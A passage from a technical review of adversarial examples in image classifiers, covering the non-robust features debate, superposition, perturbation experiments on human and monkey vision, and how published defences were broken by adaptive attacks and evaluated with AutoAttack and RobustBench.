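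Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. He trained a network briefly, until it was about 63% accurate, and used it to label the CIFAR-10 training images. He kept only the 18,768 images it mislabelled and trained a new network on them with the wrong labels. The new network reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. In another experiment, he used a digit classifier to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A second network trained on those pictures and labels reached 91% accuracy on real digits.

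Wallace interprets both his results and the original ones as distillation, in which a new model recovers much of what an old one learned from the old model's answers. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who also wrote the original paper, agreed in *Discussion and Author Responses* that something like this happens. But they argued that it supports their view, since a new network could not do well on real photographs unless the features it recovered were useful there. The two experiments also differ, because Wallace's labels come from the first network and carry information about it. In the next-class data, each label depends only on the true class, so any information about the first network must be in the perturbation.

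### Adversarial examples without useful features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for perturbations that fool one network without containing anything useful. He expected ordinary PGD to pick up useful patterns by accident. An attack that turns a dog into an aeroplane may make the picture bluer, for example, because aeroplanes often appear against the sky. To prevent this, he trained ten more networks on the same task and searched for a change that fooled the target network f while leaving the other ten, f₁ to f₁₀, correct. With t as the target class and y as the true class, the search minimises

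$$L(f, x+\delta, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x+\delta, y)$$

He then tested the perturbations on a newly trained network that had not been used in the search, and repeated the next-class training experiment with them. The budget was 8/255 for l_infinity and 2.5 for l_2, which is five times the l_2 budget in the original experiment.

| Attack | Fools the target network | Fools a fresh network | Correct labels after next-class training | Shifted labels after next-class training |
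|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, l_infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| With ten extra networks, l_infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, l_2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| With ten extra networks, l_2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new perturbations fooled the target network almost every time, but they rarely fooled other networks, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. Adversarial examples of this kind therefore exploit quirks of one trained network rather than patterns that generalise.

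Nakkiran also built a task with no non-robust features in the ordinary sense. The images are all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the training labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand l_infinity changes of up to 0.9. But when he trained a deep network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to reverse its answer on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the data. He attributes the later fragility to fitting the wrong labels, which forces the network's output to change sharply between similar images. Label noise plays a similar role in Bubeck and Sellke's theorem.

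In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results. They had meant to claim only that useful features exist and are partly responsible for adversarial examples, not that they explain every one. They restated their main thesis as "adversarial examples will not just go away as we fix bugs in our models". The two sides therefore agree on the facts, and the original paper's title is a stronger claim than the one Engstrom and colleagues were defending.

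The reply also makes the stronger claim that networks trained on next-class data follow the non-robust features more than the visible ones. The original results support this, with 43.7% correct labels and 16.2% shifted ones, but Nakkiran's l_infinity replication with ordinary PGD gives the opposite order, with 23.7% correct and 40.4% shifted. The kind of feature a network follows more evidently depends on details such as the norm and the size of the perturbation. Neither experiment measures what share of an ordinary network's fragility comes from useful features.

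### Why attacks transfer

Useful features may explain why an adversarial example for one network often fools another. If both networks learn the same fragile pattern from similar data, a change that reverses it will mislead them both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on next-class images made with one ResNet-50, a standard image network. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from these images. This is a correlation across five designs, and some other similarity between them could explain it. But Nakkiran's experiment was an intervention. When he made perturbations that did not transfer between networks, networks also stopped learning anything useful from them. Engstrom and colleagues found that his dataset fell on the same trend line as the five designs.

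### What counts as a feature

The formal definition of a non-robust feature includes unintended cases. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) combines a robust, useful feature with a faint one that is unrelated to the label. The combined feature predicts the label because of its robust part, and an attacker can reverse it by changing the faint part. It therefore counts as useful and non-robust, even though the faint part predicts nothing. Nakkiran calls the definition vacuous for a related reason, since every dataset has non-robust features under it.

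Such mixtures cannot explain the result of the next-class experiment, because a perturbation would have changed only the useless part of the mixture, and the new network would have learned to associate the useful part with the wrong class. So the experiment supports a stronger claim than the definition can express. Goh also found a more natural example in photographs of trucks and frogs. He broke the images down into separate linear patterns, and no single pattern was clearly both useful and fragile. Adding up many weak, fragile patterns produced a feature that was both, much as in the example with 400 faint features.

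Li and colleagues propose a stricter test: a real feature should be useful for more than one kind of learning. They used the rebuilding method to make robust and non-robust versions of the training data, then trained networks on them, both with labels and through three tasks that need no labels. Those tasks were matching altered copies of the same image (contrastive learning), filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. The researchers fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned and divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy obtained from natural images.

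On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, this ratio was 0.88 for the robust data and 0.65 for the non-robust data when networks were trained with labels. When they learned by removing noise, it was 0.86 and 0.14. On CIFAR-10, contrastive learning gave 0.79 and 0.43. Adversarial examples also hardly transferred between networks trained in different ways. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

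Part of that gap may come from how they made the images. The examples they show started from random noise, and the non-robust ones still look like noise. In the original paper, starting from noise instead of photographs cut the accuracy of networks trained on non-robust data from 87.7% to 45.6%, even with labels. A method that learns without labels, from the structure of the images, could lose even more accuracy. Whatever the cause, poor results without labels don't undo the finding that networks trained with labels can classify ordinary photographs from these patterns. The disagreement is partly about whether to call such patterns real.

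### What changes under adversarial training

If adversarial training discourages fragile features, robust networks should depend more on patterns that people recognise. One way to check is to display the gradient, which attackers use to choose perturbations, as a picture of which pixels matter to the network's answer. This picture looks like noise for ordinary networks, but Tsipras and colleagues observed in 2018 that it tends to resemble the photographed object for adversarially trained ones. Later researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned.

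Ilyas and colleagues prove a version of this for the simple case of two classes that have normal distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. The most accurate classifier is linear, with weights Σ⁻¹μ, so it puts a large weight on any direction with little variance, even if the classes barely differ along it. Adversarial training with an l_2 budget makes the classifier behave as if Σ were closer to a multiple of the identity matrix, which reduces that weight.

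Suppose μ is (1, 0.2) and the two coordinates have variances of 1 and 0.01. The ordinary weights are then (1, 20), which point almost entirely along the second coordinate, 76 degrees away from the line between the class means. The classifier is 98.7% accurate, but an attacker with an l_2 budget of 0.3 can reduce that to 33%. For one strength of adversarial training, the formula in the paper replaces the variances with 1.46 and 0.31. The new weights are about (0.69, 0.66), only 32 degrees from the line between the means. Clean accuracy falls to 88%, but accuracy under the same attack is 78%. In this example, the same change makes the classifier more robust and its gradient easier to interpret, but reduces its accuracy on unmodified inputs.

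Inverting a network's representation is another way to see what it has learned. The experimenter starts from noise and adjusts it until the network's last hidden layer responds as it does to a chosen photograph, as in the rebuilding experiment above. The result resembles the photograph if the network is robust, but not if it is ordinary, although the ordinary network's layer responds almost identically to both images. An ordinary network can therefore represent two images in nearly the same way even when they look unrelated to people. "Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations" (Engstrom et al., 2019), by the same six researchers as the relabelling experiment, studied such inversions and proposed robustness as a way to steer networks towards more human-like representations.

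In the same year, Santurkar and colleagues used a single robust classifier to create and edit images. Their method repeatedly changes an image to raise the classifier's score for a chosen class, which is essentially PGD with a large perturbation budget. Recognisable features of the class appear, even though nobody trained the network to generate images. The same method applied to an ordinary classifier tends to produce something that looks like the starting image with added noise.

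Robust networks may also be more useful for new tasks. In transfer learning, a developer takes a network trained on a large dataset, such as ImageNet, and adapts it to another task with less data. Salman and colleagues reported in 2020 that robust ImageNet networks often did better than ordinary ones after such adaptation, although they were less accurate on ImageNet itself. This fits the idea that robust networks learn more general features, but adversarial training changes many things about a network, and the result doesn't identify which of them helps.

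Nakano (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer*, studied a different use, repainting a photograph in the style of another picture by matching a network's internal responses. This works well with VGG, an older design, but fails with an ordinary ResNet. Nakano found that it does work with a robust ResNet. The difficulty is that VGG's answers are not much more robust than those of an ordinary ResNet, so Engstrom and colleagues measured the robustness of individual layers instead. For a layer f, they computed

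$$R(f) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x_1}\big[\max_{x'} \|f(x') - f(x_1)\|_2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{x_1,x_2}\big[\|f(x_1) - f(x_2)\|_2\big]}$$

where x′ ranges over a small ball around x₁. The ratio compares the largest change an attacker can cause in the layer with the usual difference between two images, so a low value means a robust layer. VGG's first few layers were almost as robust as those of the robust ResNet, and layers with lower ratios generally gave better repainted pictures. These are correlations over a few designs, but they suggest that parts of a network can be robust when its final answer is not.

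Mangal and colleagues see robustness as a path to "conceptual soundness", a network's tendency to use features that people would accept as reasons for its answer. As an example of unsoundness, they describe a model that labels a cat "dog" because it has learned to associate tennis balls with dogs. Robustness to small perturbations wouldn't necessarily correct that mistake, because a small change can't remove a large, clearly visible object like a tennis ball. The ball can therefore meet the definition of a robust feature even though it is the wrong feature to use. Adversarial training favours patterns that survive small changes, which in photographs are often ones people notice, but it doesn't distinguish relevant objects from irrelevant ones.

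### Readable gradients without adversarial training

Methods other than adversarial training can also produce gradients that resemble objects. Kaur and colleagues reported in 2019 that classifiers made robust by randomised smoothing have such gradients. Srinivas and colleagues found them in networks trained with a penalty on large gradients, as well as in smoothed and adversarially trained ones. They attribute the effect to robustness in particular directions. If a network responds little to changes that would make an image look unnatural, its gradient must point mostly along changes that keep the image looking natural.

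These results weaken any claim that readable gradients come specifically from training on adversarial examples. They do not separate readable gradients from robustness, since all of these methods also make networks more robust. Ganz and colleagues tested the opposite direction by training networks to have perceptually aligned gradients, and found that this made them more robust. Interventions therefore support a link in both directions, but a readable gradient does not guarantee robustness.

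### Superposition

Superposition is a possible cause of fragility that lies inside the network rather than in the images. Researchers who study how networks work internally often assume that a layer represents each feature as a direction in the space of its units' activity. A layer with n units can have at most n directions at right angles to one another, but it can store more than n features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. In a layer with two units, for example, three features can point 120 degrees apart, but fully activating one then changes the reading of each of the others by −0.5.

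Such interference does little harm if most images activate only a few features. A network can also learn to ignore weak readings. But an attacker can slightly activate many features at once. If 100 features each overlap a target feature by 0.05, activating each by 0.1 changes the target's reading by 0.5. With random signs, the typical change would be only 0.05. This is the arithmetic of Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation, applied to features inside the network instead of pixels.

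In 2022, Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in toy models that compress a list of features into a smaller number of units and then reconstruct it. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the experiment with 100 features and 20 units. They controlled the amount of superposition indirectly, by varying how often each feature appeared in the data, because a model stores more features when they are rarer. They trained 30 models, with each feature's frequency ranging from every input to a tenth of inputs. Using Elhage and colleagues' attack, they found a correlation of about 0.99 between vulnerability and the number of features stored per unit.

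Gorton and Lewis's own attack changes each input by 10% of the average input length, in the direction of the gradient. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a marked dip where the model stored features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. Making features rarer also changes the test inputs, so the experiment does not vary superposition alone. Gorton and Lewis argue that this change should, if anything, make the models look more robust and hide some of the effect.

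Gorton and Lewis also made models more robust, by training them on an equal mix of clean and adversarial inputs, and measured the effect on superposition. These models stored fewer features per unit than ordinary models did for the same data. In the pair of models they examined most closely, interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary model as in the robust one. But many adversarially trained models were more robust than their amount of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis suggest that robustness depends on how the features overlap as well as how many there are.

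For real networks, they have evidence in one direction only. They took versions of ResNet18 that Salman and colleagues had trained on ImageNet with l_2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. Nobody knows the true features of such a network, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's activity from a small number of learned features. With the same number of active features, the reconstructions were better for the more robust networks. They take this as a sign of less superposition and say they have no other explanation for it. One alternative is that a robust network ignores fine detail, so its activity varies in simpler ways and is easier to reconstruct however it stores its features. The experiment shows that adversarial training changed the reconstruction error, but the reduction in superposition is an inference from that change.

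Adversarial examples also activated more of the learned features than clean images did. In the last stage of the network, the average number of active features rose from 126 to 351 under PGD, but only to 128 under the one-step attack. Gorton and Lewis corrected this comparison in September 2025 after finding that an error in their plotting code had exaggerated the difference. The increase under PGD fits their account, but they compare attacked images only with clean ones, so it might be that any unusual input activates extra features in an autoencoder. Testing random noise of the same size would help show whether it does.

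If superposition is a major cause of fragility, robust networks may have to be larger, because a network that stores fewer features per unit needs more units to hold the same number. This would add to the reasons given in the theoretical work. Gorton and Lewis accept that fragility may have other causes and that they cannot measure how much superposition contributes in real networks.

Gorton and Lewis's account is also compatible with useful non-robust features. They explain the relabelling experiment by saying that perturbations activate interfering combinations of features that are useful in themselves, so a new network can learn from them. Interference specific to one network might also explain why Nakkiran's perturbations fool only the network he designed them for. Testing that would require changing superposition in a real network without changing its training data or directly changing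 its robustness, and Gorton and Lewis know of no method for controlling superposition.

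## Comparisons with human and animal vision

People and networks have not faced the same test of robustness to small perturbations, because nobody can compute the gradient of a brain. Experimenters can only design perturbations on networks and try them on people. If the perturbations don't fool people, people may be robust, or the experimenters may have tried the wrong perturbations. Many researchers have nevertheless taken people's apparent immunity as a sign that networks and brains see in different ways.

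### Brief glimpses

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, designed their experiment to give such perturbations a good chance of affecting people. They optimised each perturbation against ten networks at once, because a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another system. They also blurred each network's input roughly as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. Their 38 participants saw a picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, then a series of flickering masks, and chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog". People make some mistakes even on unaltered pictures when they see them this briefly, which makes a small effect measurable. The brain also has little time to use its feedback connections, which probably makes its processing more like a single pass through a network.

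The perturbations had an l_infinity size of 32/255, four times the usual limit, and people could see them. As a control, the team flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it, which made it almost harmless to networks. Each participant worked on one to three pairs of classes, giving 91 sets of answers. In 61 of these, accuracy was lower with the adversarial perturbation than with the flipped one. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with the same design and participant numbers, and reports that errors increased by four to nine percentage points.

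A perturbation might cause errors just by hiding part of the animal. Elsayed and colleagues therefore included pictures for which both labels were wrong, such as an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" when the choices were "cat" and "dog". With a slightly larger budget of 40/255, people chose the targeted label more often than chance for all three pairs of classes. So people could pick up some information about the target from the perturbations.

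People with unlimited time were generally not fooled. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback in the brain may make people robust once it has time to act, or that people may remain vulnerable to perturbations that no one can find using networks without such feedback. The experiment is compatible with both explanations.

### Unlimited viewing

Veerabadran and colleagues measured small effects without putting participants under time pressure. They showed two versions of the same photograph side by side and asked a question that could not be answered from the photograph's visible content. For example, both pictures might show an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards another class, and the participant had to say which looked more like a cat. About 390 people took part in each of three such experiments, with l_infinity budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255.

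Even at a budget of 2, people followed the perturbation on 52% of trials in the omelette design, slightly more often than chance. A network that was not used to create the perturbations followed them 85.3% of the time when it made the same kind of choice. If both responded to the perturbation on some trials and guessed on the rest, people would have responded on 4% of trials and the network on about 71%.

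The omelette question is odd, and people may interpret it in different ways. The other two experiments avoided this problem but had other weaknesses. In one, people compared a cat made more cat-like with the same cat made less cat-like, and they might just have been responding to sharpening or blurring. In the other, they compared a perturbation with its mirror image, which looked less distorted. People's choices were biased in the predicted direction in all three experiments, so none of these weaknesses is likely to explain the whole effect. However, people made few errors when labelling single pictures, even at a budget of 16.

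The shared sensitivity doesn't seem to depend on a brain-like network design. Perturbations from networks built on attention, which compares distant parts of an image directly, influenced people at least as much as those from convolutional networks, whose design owes more to the visual system. In a direct comparison, people more often thought the attention network's perturbations, which contained more edges, resembled the target class. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks respond to some of the same subtle statistical patterns in natural images.

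Experiments in which people choose from a fixed list of answers can exaggerate such agreement. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could anticipate the labels that machines give to many kinds of adversarial image, including patterns like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reported that this agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and images. Participants seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. When the team controlled which images and answers people saw, agreement fell to near chance. The omelette design is less open to this objection, because people chose differently between the same two pictures depending on which class the question named.

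### Recordings from monkey neurons

A person's answer shows only the final outcome of visual processing. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, attacked an earlier step. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain's main pathway for recognising objects. For each site i, they estimated

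$$\tilde s_i(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} |r_i(x) - r_i(x+\delta)|\Big]$$

where r_i is the site's response to an image and σ_i is the standard deviation of its responses to many clean images. Dividing by σ_i makes it possible to compare a neural site, measured in spikes per second, with a unit in a network.

The team could not compute gradients for the monkey, so they started with an adversarially trained network as a substitute. They ran PGD on the network to perturb images and showed the monkey the clean and perturbed images for 100 milliseconds each. They then retrained the network to predict the recorded responses and used it to design the next day's images. Between the second and sixth days, the effect of perturbations with an l_2 norm of 1 grew 2.7-fold.

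For perturbation budgets from 1 to 10, the monkey's neural sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units in the last hidden layer of an ordinary ResNet50, but slightly more sensitive than the corresponding units in adversarially trained networks. Guo and colleagues attacked the networks with full access and up to 100 restarts, but attacked the monkey only through an approximate model, so the neural sites' true sensitivity could be higher than they measured. This strengthens the finding that the sites are more sensitive than adversarially trained networks, but it also means that the tenfold difference from the ordinary network may be an overestimate.

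Some of the effective perturbations were almost invisible. When 50 people judged whether two pictures were identical, they detected changes of length 1 with 51% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. At one site, a larger change, of length 2.5, made pictures of dogs, its least preferred category, produce as strong a response as its preferred category. The average site needed a length of about 4 for the same effect. At a length of 10, responses to pictures from non-preferred categories averaged 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for preferred categories, although the altered pictures usually didn't look like the preferred category.

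These results cover single sites, and the monkey did not have to identify anything. Guo and colleagues suggest that the brain may correct such disturbances by combining signals from many neurons, or that recognition may be less robust than it seems. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) extended the method to activity across many neurons in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*. They made subtle changes to ordinary scenes to produce patterns of activity they had chosen in advance.

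### Changing what people report

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested whether recognition is vulnerable too. They used ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet50 to design perturbations, then asked 119 online participants to sort the perturbed pictures into nine animal categories. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds without a mask.

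Perturbations from the ordinary network had little effect on people, but those from a network adversarially trained with an l_2 budget of 3 had a large effect. When these perturbations had a length of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the perturbations were designed to target a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Blending in a picture from the target category, up to the same length, did not have this effect. The disruption was largely the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so it did not depend on people seeing the image only briefly.

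Gaziv and colleagues call a perturbation of length 30 small, because random noise of that length doesn't impair people's recognition and two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. But 30 is ten times the network's training budget, and a perturbation of that length, spread evenly over the picture, changes each colour value by about 20 out of 255. The earlier example from Tramèr and colleagues turned a goldfinch into a pineapple with a perturbation of length 19. Guo and colleagues, two of whom also worked on this experiment, had written that anyone can fool people with an l_2 budget above 20 by pasting in an object.

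The experiment counts every departure from the original label as an error. But if someone redraws a dog until most people see a cat, "cat" may be the right answer. The results are therefore stronger evidence that people and robust networks respond to similar features than that human vision has a hidden flaw. Raising the robust networks' training budget from 1 to 3 improved their match with people, but a budget of 10 gave no clear further improvement and produced less effective perturbations.

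### Model metamers

All these experiments test whether a system is too sensitive to small changes. As the invariance errors on digits showed, a network may also be insensitive to differences that matter to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activity at some stage of a model as a natural image or sound. The researchers generated metamers much as in the inversion experiments described earlier, then measured whether people could recognise them.

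The two tests are independent. Robustness requires a model to give the same answer to inputs that look the same to people. The metamer test requires people to assign the same class to inputs that produce the same response in the model. A classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust but fails the metamer test completely. A model that copies its input passes the metamer test without recognising anything, because each input's only metamer is itself.

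In each image experiment, 20 to 23 people sorted images into 16 categories. Metamers from the early stages of ordinary networks were easy to recognise. Those from the last stages mostly looked like noise, and people's accuracy fell to near chance, although the networks still classified them correctly. Training on much larger datasets, training without labels, and training that makes networks rely less on texture didn't solve the problem. In networks that recognise spoken words, late-stage metamers also sounded like noise.

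Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognise in both vision and hearing, while training on random perturbations of the same size did not. The likely reason is that each ordinary network discards information in its own way, so many strange inputs produce the same activity in one network but not in others. When Feather and colleagues tested each network's metamers on other networks, those networks recognised the same ones that people did, and they recognised metamers from adversarially trained networks more often than those from ordinary ones. Adversarial training therefore seems to remove some of a network's peculiarities, since replacing them with new ones should not have made its metamers easier for other networks to recognise. People still had trouble with many metamers generated from the networks' late stages.

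The amount of robustness doesn't explain the improvement. Across 26 vision models, robustness and recognisability correlated at 0.73, but this came mostly from the difference between models with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained models, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. One smoothed the image information each time before lowering its resolution, and the other began with a noisy block modelled on the first visual area of the brain. People recognised the smoothing network's metamers much more often.

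### Probing models of the brain

To use a network as a model of vision, neuroscientists fit a linear formula that predicts recorded brain activity from the activity in one of the network's layers. Many different networks now predict such recordings about equally well. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, used small perturbations to tell them apart. They fitted 14 standard networks and several adversarially trained ones to brain scans of four people who had viewed 1,000 photographs, focusing on regions that respond to faces, bodies and places. Then they searched for perturbations that changed the predicted responses.

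Perturbations with an l_2 length of 5 sharply changed the standard models' predictions, though pilot tests suggested that people could not see them. A perturbation designed for one standard model rarely affected another, so models with similar accuracy were relying on different patterns. The adversarially trained models' predictions changed less, and perturbations designed for these models transferred better. When the researchers allowed larger changes, these perturbations also became meaningful to people. For instance, those designed to raise the predicted response of the face region made a picture look more like a face.

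McNeal and Ratan Murty list three limits. They studied only small changes, so another kind of model might better capture how the brain represents large differences. The work is computational, and experiments on brains still have to test its predictions. They also make no claim about how brains become robust. No participant was scanned while looking at the perturbed pictures, so the title's term "brain-like" is an inference. It rests partly on the assumption that an invisible change should not change the brain's response, but Guo and colleagues found neurons that respond to changes people could barely detect. Both could be right, because a brain scan averages over many neurons, but only new recordings can show whether they are.

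### Comparing on equal terms

The next table lists the four perturbation experiments that measured responses in people or a monkey. For l_2 budgets, the size is the change to each colour value if the budget is spread evenly over the picture.

| Experiment | Participants | Viewing time | Change per colour value, out of 255 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | 38 people | 63–71 ms, then masks | At most 32 | Four to nine points more errors than with flipped perturbations |
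| Veerabadran and colleagues | About 390 people per experiment | Unlimited | At most 2 to 16 | 52% of choices follow the perturbation at 2 (chance is 50%) |
| Guo and colleagues | One monkey, 21 sites | 100 ms | 0.7 to 6.6 | Sites slightly more sensitive than units in robust networks |
| Gaziv and colleagues | 119 people | 200 ms | Up to 20 | About 90% of answers leave the original category |

A fair comparison gives people and networks the same perturbation budget, norm, image resolution and answer choices. It also accounts for viewing time, because a standard network processes an image in one pass, while a person who can keep looking makes eye movements and uses feedback. Testing people only at 63 milliseconds could make them seem more like networks than they are, but relying only on unlimited viewing could hide a vulnerability early in visual processing.

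Neurons respond differently each time they receive the same image, whereas most networks respond identically. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) reports that adding similar noise to networks makes them less vulnerable to adversarial perturbations but somewhat less accurate on clean images. Part of an apparent difference between a brain and a network may therefore come from noise alone. Experimenters can add matching noise to the network, and can correct for the random answers people give when their attention lapses, as Gaziv and colleagues did.

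Access to gradients is the hardest condition to equalise when comparing people with networks. Nobody can have full access to a brain, so the closest match is to attack the network without full access too. Gaziv and colleagues designed perturbations on one robust network and tested them on people and on a second robust network with the same design but trained separately. For the same disruption, people needed a perturbation about twice as large as the second network did. The gap was much larger with ordinary networks, where perturbations designed on one network strongly affected another but hardly affected people.

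### More like a brain, or one difference fewer

Adversarial training changes more than the errors it targets. A network that has learned to ignore image changes of length 3 can be used to find changes of length 30 that people see as a new category. Its metamers are also easier for people to recognise, although it was not trained for that. Both results suggest that the training did more than remove one visible difference from human vision.

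But the likeness is partial, and it doesn't grow steadily with robustness. Robust networks still have metamers that people can't recognise. Neither Feather and colleagues nor McNeal and Ratan Murty found that scores for predicting brain activity distinguish models well. A match in the size of neural responses, as in the monkey experiment, doesn't show that the brain and the network compute the same thing. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) states the general point in its title. Robust networks are better than ordinary ones for finding image changes that matter to people, but high robust accuracy alone is not evidence that a network sees as people do.

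Even a closer match between adversarially trained networks and human vision would not show that brains become robust in the same way. Gaziv and colleagues explicitly avoid that claim, and Veerabadran and colleagues list other possible causes, including richer experience, the many purposes vision serves, a sense of three-dimensional structure, and feedback. Researchers have reported that giving networks a version of each of these makes them more robust, so adversarial training may produce a similar result by a quite different process.

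## The benchmark record and the reasons researchers give for continuing

Many of the comparisons with human vision used adversarially trained networks, because adversarial training is one of the few defences that have held up under repeated attack. Most other defences failed soon after publication, usually when someone designed an attack for that defence.

### Thirty-one broken defences

According to Gilmer and colleagues, three papers by Carlini, Wagner and Athalye had shown by July 2018 that 18 defences were less robust than their designers had reported. One of the three, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and circumvented seven.

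Researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the specific defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that almost no defence papers did this in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and defeated all of them, using only perturbations that the designers had claimed each defence could withstand. Most of the thirteen added no robustness. The team sent its results to the designers, and everyone who replied accepted that the attacks worked.

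Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, not at random, so their results don't show that every published defence fails. They also acknowledge that some of the techniques might help in another form. But all thirteen had passed peer review, and ten of the papers already included an attempt at an adaptive attack.

### Hidden gradients

Many of these defences had hidden the gradients that attackers follow but left the errors in place. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of an undefended network with an added last step that rounds each class score very finely. The network gives almost the same answers as before, so nearly all its adversarial examples remain. But a small enough change to the image leaves the rounded scores the same, so their gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. An attacker can get round this by comparing the scores at points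 slightly further apart, or by removing the rounding step from their own copy of the network.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists other ways to hide gradients. A defence can randomise the network or its input, so that the gradient differs from one run to the next. It can also run a network many times in sequence, feeding each output back in, so that the gradient almost vanishes or becomes enormous. Attackers' standard responses are to average the gradient over many random runs and to replace a step whose gradient is unusable with a smooth approximation when they compute the gradient.

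k-Winners-Take-All, one of the thirteen defences, hides gradients on purpose. In each layer, it keeps only the largest outputs, such as the top tenth, and sets the rest to zero. Even a tiny change to the image alters which outputs are the largest, so the loss jumps abruptly from one level to another. Between jumps it is nearly flat, and the gradient describes only that short flat stretch.

Its designers combined this with adversarial training and reported 50.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l_infinity budget of 8/255. They had tested it with gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and with adversarial examples made on separately trained copies of the network. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each step, which smooths out the jumps. Accuracy fell to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training achieves alone. The attack used during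 training had probably failed to find adversarial examples too, so the network never learned to resist them.

Designers can also hide gradients by accident. Another of the thirteen defences ended by computing log(exp(y)), which should give back y but makes the gradient numerically unstable. Attacks succeeded once that operation was removed.

Other defences failed because their designers had tested them only against existing attacks. One defence added random noise to each input because its designers assumed that noise changes the class scores of adversarial examples more than those of ordinary photographs. They reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues searched for a perturbation that would give the attacked image the same class scores as an ordinary photograph of a different class. Once they included the noise in the search, the attack always fooled the classifier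 and the detector never caught it.

A complicated defence can have a simple weakness. One classifier relied so heavily on random sampling that it had a 5 to 10% chance of misreading an unaltered digit on each try, so an attacker could keep submitting the same image until the classifier got it wrong.

One warning sign in such papers is what Gilmer and colleagues call hardness inversion, where a defence appears to do better against a stronger attacker. An attacker who can see inside a model can do everything an outsider can, so if the reported accuracy is higher against the insider, the insider's attack must have missed perturbations that work.

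In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, a blog post about the thirteen defences, Carlini (2020) writes that he had expected the answer to be a clear yes. He found that researchers were trying harder to break their own defences, but that the defences were failing in the same way as before. He was most worried that researchers argued at length that their defences didn't hide gradients, and were wrong every time. He blames this partly on incentives, since someone who spends six months building a defence and then breaks it has nothing to publish. Expert reviewers are also scarce. Each of the three main machine learning conferences was receiving 50 to 100 defence papers, so a few were bound to reach reviewers who couldn't judge the evaluation.

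### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A standard test at least stops designers from choosing a weak attack to test their own defences. Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack for this purpose in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD that need no manual tuning, FAB, which looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. It uses the same settings for every model, and an image counts as correctly classified only if the model withstands all four attacks. The variety helps because some defences defeat one kind of attack but not another, and even attacks with similar success rates often succeed on different images.

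*RobustBench* (2020) introduced a public leaderboard based on this test. The leaderboard lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack alongside the best estimate from any known attack. By 2022 it covered more than 120 models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), which proposes assembling the set of attacks automatically instead of by hand.

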